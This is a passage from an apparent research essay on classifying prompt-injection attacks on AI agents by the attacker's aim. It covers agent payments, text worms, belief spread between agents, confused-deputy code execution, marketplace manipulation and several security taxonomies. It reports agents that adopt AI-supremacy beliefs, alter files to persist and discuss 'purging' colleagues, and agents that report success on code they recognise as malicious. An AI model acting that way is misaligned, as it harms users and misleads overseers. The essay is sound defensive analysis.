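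The two attacks still succeed at different moments. A thief with a stolen password has to log in and get past the bank's checks, and the user can change the password in the meantime. When an agent makes the payment, the user has no such time to react. A tester also has to look for a transaction rather than a leaked password or a deceptive message. The desire for the user's money was familiar in 2023, but the list did not include this outcome.

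### Deleted files and a boiler switched on

Other actions can also do harm without deceiving anyone or revealing data. One of Sewani's ten injections is a command to delete files, aimed at agents that can run commands on a computer. Sewani thinks its author meant to destroy backups. Data loss was also the most common harm among the real incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, at 32 of 72, but nearly all the incidents in that group happened without an attacker. Their figures therefore show how much damage agents can do by deleting things, but they don't measure how often attackers want this.

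In June 2025 Google named calendar invitations among the channels that can carry hidden instructions. That summer, researchers showed that such an invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in a home, including the lights and a boiler. This was a demonstration with no known victims, but such an attack could also harm people in the house who had never used the assistant.

Some of these attacks are much easier to reverse than others. The owner can switch a boiler off again and may be able to restore deleted files from a backup, but a cryptocurrency payment is gone unless the recipient returns it. Of the entries on the 2023 list, theft through a payment resembles fraud, while switching on a boiler or deleting a folder is closest to intrusion, which fits less well.

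### Fraud with nobody deceived

The 2023 classification does not properly cover unauthorised payments by agents. Fraud is the closest category, but its entry describes a model that spreads a scam and a person who falls for it. In an unauthorised payment, the agent itself spends the money, and the attack succeeds when the payment goes through, even if no person is deceived.

This is a closer call than the case of the job applicants. A tester who read the entry on fraud and then saw a payment tool in the agent's description might well think of combining the two. A generous reading of the entry on intrusion could also cover the case, as with the Atlas agent's resignation letter. But neither entry's wording leads directly to testing whether the agent would pay a stranger. A tester who kept to the entry on fraud would check the agent's replies for signs of a scam, and would pass an agent that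 quietly paid $3 for a fake licence and then fixed the user's code.

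## Agents that manipulate other agents

In the Grok theft of May 2026, the attacker wrote to Grok, and a second AI system, Bankrbot, made the transfer. Attackers have more ways to reach one system through another as developers build more software from several cooperating agents and let agents deal with strangers' agents.

"Agents manipulating agents" can mean three different situations. The table shows who writes the injected text in each and what they stand to gain.

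| Situation | Injector | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text copies itself from agent to agent | An outsider who sends an email or plants a web page | Whatever the text requests, from many victims instead of one |
| A hijacked agent misuses its partners' trust | An outsider whose text that agent reads | Powers the hijacked agent lacks, such as running code |
| An agent works for a rival party | The rival, who is a participant in the deal | A sale, a better price or a larger share of the market |

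In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated an email worm, a prompt injection that copies itself by email, and classified it as malware. They left for future research how injections spread among cooperating agents and how agents deceive the models supervising them. They did not discuss agents that negotiate for opposing parties.

### Worms made of text

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a worm for email assistants and named it Morris II, after the program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They define the text behind it by its effect on a model G. Let x be the attacker's text, w and y whatever surrounds it, and ‖ "joined to". The text replicates itself if

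G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x,

which means that the model's output contains both the harm the attacker wants (the payload) and a fresh copy of x. The next model that reads this output then receives the same text.

In the researchers' main experiment, the assistant stores the emails it receives. To draft a reply, it retrieves the k stored emails that seem most relevant and gives them to the model, so a poisoned email can have no effect until a later message causes the assistant to retrieve it. The researchers took recent emails from one author's mailbox, added a poisoned one, and had Gemini and ChatGPT draft replies at ten values of k, from 5 to 50. The payload made the assistant copy email addresses and phone numbers from the stored emails into its reply.

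The worm spreads only if the assistant retrieves the poisoned email and the model then copies its text, so the rate of spread is the probability of retrieval multiplied by the probability of copying. As k, the number of emails retrieved, grows, retrieval becomes more likely but copying becomes less reliable. With Gemini and k between 5 and 15, the model copied the text every time it received it, but the poisoned email was retrieved in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases, so the worm spread at that same rate. With k between 20 and 30, the rate rose to between 20 and 50 per cent. Above 30, it fell to about 10 per cent because the model seldom copied the text.

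The aims, data theft and spam, were familiar. The spam version hid its text in an image. The stolen details went to whoever the assistant was answering, so an attacker would apparently have to be one of those people to collect them. The researchers ran all of this on an application they had written. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their 2025 revision, which used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Over 20 hops, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the text and carried out the payload nearly every time, while the rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64 per cent.

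Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied how a malicious prompt spreads between agents that divide the work within a single application. To steal customer data from the application, an attacker needs one agent that reads outside documents, another that can open the database and a third that can write code to send the data out. Only the first agent sees the attacker's document.

The researchers compared text that copies itself with text that only passes an instruction to the next agent. When every agent could see the whole conversation, copying usually helped but wasn't essential, and non-copying text did slightly better in data thefts involving more than three agents. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, non-copying text often failed to get past the second agent. Copying therefore matters most when the attacker's text can't otherwise reach the agent with the capabilities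 the attacker needs. Attacks on GPT-3.5 failed more often than attacks on GPT-4o, largely because the weaker model made mistakes in following the attacker's instructions.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one compromised agent at the start. The attacker's text reached every agent in the smallest town in 4.7 turns and every agent in the largest in about 11. It spread this far only if it also made the agents' memory system rate it as important. Otherwise, it died out after three turns. As a defence, they labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone lowered the success rate by only 5 per cent, but adding a symbol that separated the user's words from the agents' stopped every attack they tried. They had written those attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones might get through.

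Later demonstrations came closer to software that people use. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports what it describes as the first known complete chain, from initial infection to lasting control and further spread, in a production-scale agent ecosystem. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one, which reverses a traditional security assumption. This is probably because an agent takes in the attacker's instructions when it loads the file.

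Researchers created all of these worms. *Compositional Threat Analysis* treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one is spreading through public email.

### A coding team that took up whales

The worms above carry a fixed text from one system to the next. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether a belief or goal could spread through ordinary conversation, with each agent passing it on in its own words. They had six agents work on a shared software project and used one agent's standing instructions to give it a belief and the task of spreading it. That agent could only send messages to the others. The experiment assumes that an attacker already controls one of the agents.

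The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to AI dominance over humans. The researchers refined the first agent's instructions by trial and error, and counted another agent as converted only if its final notes clearly advocated the belief. One group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the love of whales. They wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email.

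The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Gemini agents that adopted the belief often altered files so that the belief would survive a restart, and discussed "purging" colleagues that hadn't adopted it. They probed the cloud system they ran on in only one of 20 trials. Beliefs spread poorly when the first agent could contact just one colleague, because they usually failed to pass from that colleague to the next agent.

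In a second experiment, agents met briefly in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. If a meeting passes an idea on with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others, so a one-in-five chance requires more than five meetings. But the content often changed over a chain of up to ten hops. For example, a belief in American dominance turned into concern for the stability of the Linux computers the agents ran on. The researchers developed some versions that kept most of their content, but many others faded. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a particular outcome, because a message can keep spreading after its content no longer supports that outcome.

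A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions gave nearly total protection, and Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. That assessment seems fair. Adding the warning takes a developer almost no effort, although it helps only those who know to add it.

### Trust between partners

In many systems, a coordinating agent divides the user's request among specialist agents, such as one that reads web pages and another that runs code. The coordinator uses their reports to choose the next step. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed how an attacker can exploit those reports. The planted text looked like an ordinary error message, so the agent that read it relayed it as its own account of what had happened. The coordinator acted on that report by having another agent run the attacker's program.

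Security specialists call the reading agent here a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The reading agent couldn't run code itself, but unlike the attacker, it had contact with an agent that could.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family. The agents ran code from a malicious web page in 45 to 64 per cent of attempts, depending on the set-up, although averaging the study's figures for individual models gives slightly higher rates in most cases. The researchers also tried to steal personal data on CrewAI and succeeded in 3 to 65 per cent of attempts. These models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

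Refusals by individual agents did not reliably protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered that the code be run. A developer who tests each agent separately would miss failures like these.

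Triedman and colleagues argue that this is a new threat, distinct from indirect prompt injection, because ordinary injections almost never worked on the same systems. But their comparison covers three older templates, so it can't show that injection in general fails there. The attack also fits the usual definition of indirect injection, because it starts with planted text on a web page. The researchers found a more effective method of attack. Its goals in their study are running code on the user's device and stealing the user's data, which fall under intrusion and information gathering on the 2023 list.

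An attacker might also exploit how agents get their roles. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes systems that assign roles such as "security agent" according to the task, and suggests that someone who tampers with the task description could get a malicious agent into a trusted role. It also notes that an injection in a shared message history can reach every agent that processes that history.

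### Agents from different companies

Trust is harder to establish when the agents belong to different organisations. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let such agents work together. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do. A client agent sends a task to a remote agent, which exchanges messages with the client as it works and then returns the result.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared A2A with MCP, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. They identified twelve protocol-level risks and divided the threats into three groups: false identities and improper access, tampering with the supply of agents and tools, and interference with their operation. Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, but its design assumes that everyone cooperates and defines no explicit threat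 model. The study analyses designs rather than incidents, and its one measurement concerns MCP, so it can't show how often anyone exploits these weaknesses.

A2A uses established web standards to check identities. This should make it harder to pose as someone else's agent, but a correctly identified agent can still be dishonest. An agent's owner writes its card, and other agents may rely on that card when choosing which agent to use. An owner who wants business therefore has a motive to exaggerate, just as a tool's supplier does when writing the tool's description.

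### Rivals in a simulated market

Identity checks do little against a rival's agent, because it is a legitimate participant that is expected to pursue different goals. The injector is the business or person behind the agent, who hopes to sell more or get a better price. The other side's user bears the loss, along with any honest competitor who would otherwise have made the sale.

Microsoft researchers built a market in which agents on both sides search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all of them fictional restaurants or building contractors. They measured how well agent-made purchases served the customer with the formula

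U = V × F − P.

V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, F is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 if not, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants a $10 meal at a restaurant with parking, V is $20, and a suitable meal for $9 gives a utility of $11. The same meal at a restaurant without parking gives a utility of -$9, because the customer has paid and still lacks what they asked for.

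Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents by inventing awards or reviews, spreading fear about competitors, or injecting instructions to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant to all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger of two injections. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injections often redirected every payment to the manipulator, and invented credentials also increased the manipulator's sales.

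These businesses put their manipulation in descriptions written beforehand, so this part of the experiment doesn't show what an agent could achieve by bargaining.

Businesses could exploit the market without making false statements, because every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. The models accepted first offers 60 to 100 per cent of the time, while third offers had almost no chance in most conditions. Even Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore win customers by replying faster instead of offering better food or lower prices. The owner-authority rule does not count a quick reply as an attack, since any business may answer as fast as it likes, but it does count an invented health scare about a competitor, because a business has no authority to declare another restaurant unsafe.

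### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that appeared in late January 2026, is probably the largest public meeting place for agents. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Quand les agents IA échappent au contrôle*, agents post, interact and vote there on their own. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*.

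About 2.6 per cent of the posts contain injections, according to InternetUA's *ШІ не захопив світ, але проблема вже існує* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune. A public dataset by one individual, DavidTKeane's *moltbook-agent-social-ai-prompt-injection-dataset*, has about 3,080 entries. Neither figure shows that any agent obeyed an injection. They also can't show that agents came up with the attacks, because people can tell their agents what to post. InternetUA reports that people produced some of the network's most viral screenshots to advertise their own apps.

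Moltbook is good evidence that people try injections where agents gather, but weak evidence that those injections cause harm. They still could, because many of the agents there run on OpenClaw and can use tools on their owners' computers. The Grok theft caused a loss, but the attack did not spread beyond the two systems involved.

### Longer routes to old aims

Self-copying text and misplaced trust both lead to outcomes on the 2023 list. Lee and Tiwari present their attack as extending that list to groups of agents, and they tested it with data theft, scams, malware and manipulated content. A tester who had only the 2023 definitions would have looked for stolen data whether an application had one agent or five.

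*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats injection in groups of agents as a distinct kind of failure. It argues that this failure cannot occur in a system with one model because it depends on messages between agents, shared assumptions about trust and a lack of checks at the boundaries. This is right about how the system fails, and a developer who protects only the system's entry point will leave the inner agents exposed. But the attacker's aim is the same whether they steal a customer database through one agent or four.

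### Prices, rankings and votes

The case for a new aim is stronger when the attacker wants to change a result that a group of agents produces together. Suppose 100 agents vote on which project to fund, and without interference the result would be 52 to 48. An attacker who changes three votes from the winning side reverses it. The other 97 agents behave as before, and the three may give sensible reasons for their choice. A seller could also try to push up the price that many buyers' agents settle on, or someone on Moltbook could try to raise a post's ranking. Popularity there is concentrated on relatively few posts, much as it is on human forums, so an attacker who controlled the votes would have a large influence on what other agents read.

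One agent manipulating another could be classed as manipulated content with a machine as the reader. The 2023 list already includes automated systems as possible victims, and a false claim is the same kind of attack whether a person or software reads it.

The reply is largely correct for a seller's agent that lies to a buyer's agent. The seller wants a favourable judgement of its own goods, as do sellers who write to influence a chatbot, and the lie would be manipulated content if it reached a person. But the 2023 entry describes a model that stands between a user and the information they requested, and it attributes the harm to the user's excessive trust in the answer. A tester would look for a false or slanted answer. The vote may contain no such answer, because no user asked a question and a preference can't be checked against the facts, and the damage appears only in the total.

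Redirecting a whole team, as in the whale experiment, is harder to classify. The entry on intrusion covers control of a victim's model, and a tester might well extend it to six models that share a task. It fits less well if nobody gives the later agents orders and each one adopts the goal from another agent.

Under the three grades, steering a collective outcome among agents is absent from the 2023 classification. The paper discusses political campaigns aimed at large numbers of people, and its future-work list covers how injections might move through a group, but neither mentions a result that the agents reach together. There is still little evidence that anyone wants such a result. The mind-virus experiments counted converted agents, and the simulated-market experiments counted payments to individual businesses, so neither tested an attempt to change a price or the result of a vote. Testing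 for such an attempt would require running the same group with and without the injection and comparing the outcomes, even if every agent had passed when tested alone.

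## How later classifications filed these attacks

Security organisations revised their lists in 2025 and 2026, once agents were common, and mostly added new attack routes. Several lists now have separate headings for poisoned tools and messages between agents. There is still no heading for site owners who deter automated readers, and barely one for authors who want a favourable judgement. Most of these lists sort attacks in a way that would have hidden a new aim, although specialists may have looked for new aims and found none.

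### What each list sorts by

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy comes closest to sorting attacks by aim. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) group attacks on generative AI under four goals: disrupting a system, making it produce output that suits the attacker, extracting restricted information, and getting around limits on its use. They define these goals as properties of the system that the attacker wants to violate, which isn't quite the same as the outcome the attacker wants. A thief who gets an agent to empty an account and a candidate who gets an undeserved interview both violate integrity, but they have little else in common.

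In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which presents its ten entries as a response to incidents. The entries describe different parts of an attack. "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" is a route, "Unexpected Code Execution" is a result, and "Agent Goal Hijack" is something done to the agent. "Goal" there means the agent's goal, not the attacker's. The example for this entry is EchoLeak, in which the attacker could steal data, but an attack with a quite different aim would get the same label.

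MITRE ATLAS has two levels. A tactic is what the adversary is trying to do at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of doing it. MITRE defines the execution tactic as trying to run malicious code, and notes that attackers often combine it with other steps to reach a broader goal such as stealing data. A tactic is therefore closer to a step toward the attacker's aim than to the aim itself.

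Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025) lists failures and includes an attacker's aims only as causes of them. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own products to find weaknesses, used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The team applied it to existing agents and to ones Microsoft expected to see.

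In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) group 38 threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) into five categories, according to the kind of countermeasure each threat needs. To find the threats, they asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each part of the protocol, then dropped any that nobody had demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use.

### Where the five cases went

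In the table, "own entry" means a heading or its definition names the attack or its route. "Example only" means the attack appears only as an example under another heading. "General entry" means the nearest heading is broad, such as prompt injection, and would cover the attack without naming it. Except for NIST, the table is based only on headings and short definitions, so a classification marked "general entry" could still include the attack as an example.

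| Case | NIST | OWASP list for agents | ATLAS entries on agent tools | Microsoft | MCP-38 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners against automated readers | General entry | General entry | General entry | General entry | General entry |
| Authors seeking a favourable judgement | General entry | General entry | General entry | General entry | Own entry in part, for biased choice of tools |
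| Poisoned tools | Example only (plugins) | Own entry | Own entries | Own entry, added in 2026 | Own entries |
| Payments by agents | General entry | General entry | General entry | General entry | General entry |
| Agents manipulating agents | Example only (email worm) | Own entry | General entry | Own entries | General entry |

Later classifications covered poisoned tools best, and MITRE divides them by stage. *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers an attacker who uploads a tool to a public registry, *AI Agent Tool* covers using that tool to get into a victim's software supply chain, and *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers the victim's agent calling it. If the attacker instead alters a harmless tool that the agent already uses, MITRE classifies the attack as *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* and lists its purpose as persistence.

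This helps an investigator see how far an attack got, but the four entries don't represent four different aims. MITRE also counts a tool as poisoned whether it contains malicious code or an injection, so a count of incidents under these headings would mix the two.

Shen and colleagues separate these attacks better, putting instructions hidden in a tool's description in one category and servers that change after approval in another, along with tampered software components. They complain that such a server falls under several of OWASP's entries for agents but fits none precisely.

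OWASP's list has two entries on agents that manipulate other agents. "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" covers forged messages that misdirect a group of agents, and "Cascading Failures" covers false signals that spread through automated processes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the risks on the list are "not theoretical" and name an incident for six of the ten entries, but not for these two. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) reports that Microsoft's entries include attackers who compromise an agent, slip a rogue agent into a system, or impersonate a legitimate one. All of these entries describe how one agent affects another, and none of the headings concerns a price, ranking or vote that a group of agents produces together.

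OWASP's list has no heading for payments, but "Tool Misuse" would cover an agent that pays a stranger. A tester who had that heading and was checking an agent with a payment tool would probably think of this test, and more readily than one who had only the 2023 entry on fraud. The heading also helps with deliberate destruction, which the 2023 classification lacked. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and describe agents using legitimate tools destructively. ATLAS is less helpful here. Zenity, a security firm that worked with MITRE on its agent entries, describes attackers who use an agent's ability to send emails or update customer records, but they do so to send out stolen data, and an agent that pays a false invoice may leak nothing.

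### Whether the lists agree independently

Several lists added entries for routes, but none added one for defensive injection. This agreement may not reflect independent judgments, because the people behind the lists know one another's work. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, sat on OWASP's review board, as did two leaders of Microsoft's red team. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) traces ATLAS to a list the company made with MITRE and eleven other organisations in 2020. Microsoft's taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents, and Shen and colleagues checked their candidates against both of OWASP's lists.

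Shared authorship probably makes the vocabulary more consistent, but an omission in one list could also easily carry over to the next. Five lists without an entry are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent searches would be.

NIST's taxonomy is the only one of the five that starts from the attacker's goals, so its lack of a new goal for any of the five cases is more informative. But its four goals are so broad that hardly anything could have required a fifth. The edition also dates from March 2025, before Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning and before the largest counts of injections on websites and in résumés.

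### One résumé, three labels

Suppose a job applicant's résumé includes a hidden instruction for the employer's agent to recommend them. The agent reads the instruction and puts the applicant at the top of the shortlist.

Under NIST's taxonomy, this attack is an integrity violation by indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues list the concealment separately, as a technique called injection hiding, and note that the person harmed is in many cases the system's main user, here the recruiter. The attack also harms someone who is not a user, the better candidate who loses the interview.

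The closest entry in OWASP's list is "Agent Goal Hijack", which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* describes as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions. Here, the agent was supposed to assess the applicants but instead promotes one of them. If the recruiter reads the agent's confident explanation and approves the shortlist, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" also fits. The classification therefore depends partly on the recruiter's response, even though the applicant does the same thing in both cases.

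MITRE's entries describe how an attack is delivered. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers an adversary who places malicious content where an agent's tool will retrieve it, such as a folder of documents the agent searches. The content may be false information or a prompt injection. An uploaded résumé fits this entry fairly well, except that MITRE describes content planted on a victim's system, while the employer invited this applicant to send a file.

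All three labels are defensible. If a stranger with no interest in the job instead emailed the recruiter text that made the agent recommend the same applicant, the NIST and OWASP labels would stay the same, and MITRE's could too if the agent had a tool that searches the mailbox. The defence would be quite different, because the agent could ignore the stranger's email but has to read the résumé. The applicant might also be innocent. None of the three labels shows whether the injector was a participant or a bystander, or whether the injector stood to gain. A tester who followed them would have no more reason to check whether an honest applicant loses out than one who followed the 2023 list.

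### The two that still lack an entry

Defensive injection has no heading in any of the five lists. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, mention a related case: published tools that let artists alter their images to spoil the training of any model that copies them. They acknowledge that the artists want to protect their copyright, but discuss the tools as a risk that could grow "in the hands of people with malicious intent". The tools work by data poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns, rather than prompt injection, which affects a model that is already running. But the owner's purpose is much the same in both, so the people who write these lists could have drawn on the idea that someone might attack a model to defend their own work.

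There is a reasonable case for leaving out attempts to turn agents away, because these classifications list threats and a website owner who asks an agent to leave is often exercising a right. MITRE's definitions refer to adversaries and victims, and many site owners wouldn't consider themselves adversaries. But a defensive instruction can still harm the agent's user, as with the jqwik line that told agents to delete code, and a list can include such cases without classing every owner who turns agents away as an attacker.

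Later classifications cover self-interested injection slightly better. Shen and colleagues' first category includes text that biases an agent's choice of tool, so it covers a supplier who writes a manipulative tool description. One of their sources had measured such attacks under the name "preference manipulation". The category doesn't cover job applicants or scientific authors, because it concerns the descriptions that tool servers supply. NIST's nearest example is a scam in which a chatbot recommends fraudulent products, though a seller of good products may want the recommendation just as much.

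The newer lists' omission of slanted recommendations is odd, since OWASP used a doctored résumé as an example in 2023. One likely reason is that these lists focus on agents that act. Microsoft, explaining the newer OWASP list, says agents' failures are rarely "bad output" and are better understood as bad outcomes. A slanted recommendation is bad output, and it looks like any other recommendation. Lists built from incidents also tend to miss these attacks, because stolen data and deleted files get noticed and reported, but a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that someone else's résumé contained a hidden line.

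### Sorting by aim or by route

A tester who knows the attacker's aim knows what to protect and from whom, and so what would count as a successful attack. Testing an email assistant for theft requires different tests from checking it for slanted opinions, but both would appear as "malicious email" in a list of attack routes, so a team could mark that entry complete after testing for only one.

Grouping attacks by goal leads to repetition. The index to NIST's taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under three goals and direct prompt injection under four. The goals also overlap. When an injected chatbot persuades a user to reveal their name and passes it on, as in the 2023 experiment with the journalist, Vassilev and colleagues call it a blend of an integrity attack and a privacy attack.

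A scheme that sorts attacks by aim also has no natural place for a route that serves many aims. Cisco explains that NIST's diagram of attacks on generative AI omits supply chain attacks because they are not a violation specific to a model. The index does include them, with their own number beside the four goals, in effect adding a route to a list of aims.

Sorting attacks by route or mechanism shows a developer where to put a defence. Shen and colleagues separate instructions in a tool's description, instructions in a web page, and a server that changes after approval, because each needs a different remedy: checking the descriptions, keeping fetched text apart from instructions, and signing each version of the server so that changes show. They argue that a label as broad as "prompt injection" is of little practical use when the countermeasures differ this much. They are right, and NIST seems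 to accept this in practice, since it discusses the effects of indirect injection goal by goal but gives one list of defences for all of them.

Lists of routes go out of date quickly, however. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS's "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in October 2025. Microsoft revised its list after fourteen months, in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). Feedbagel's *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy* lists seven additions, including supply chain compromise and goal hijacking. Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks by threat in 2023 partly to avoid this problem.

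Sorting by defence is also untidy in practice. *MCP-38* is supposed to match each category to one kind of engineering response, but its category for identity and supply chain problems needs cryptographic signatures for some threats and ordinary careful programming for others. Another category is defined by two outcomes, data theft and wasted resources, so Shen and colleagues evidently found it hard to leave aims out altogether.

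It makes most sense to plan tests by starting with the attacker's aims and then listing the routes for each. A recruitment agent might read résumés, receive email and use one outside tool server. If the attacker's possible aims are stealing applicants' data and winning a recommendation, there are six combinations of aim and route. A tester who listed only the routes would have three tests and, if in a hurry, would probably check each only for leaked data.
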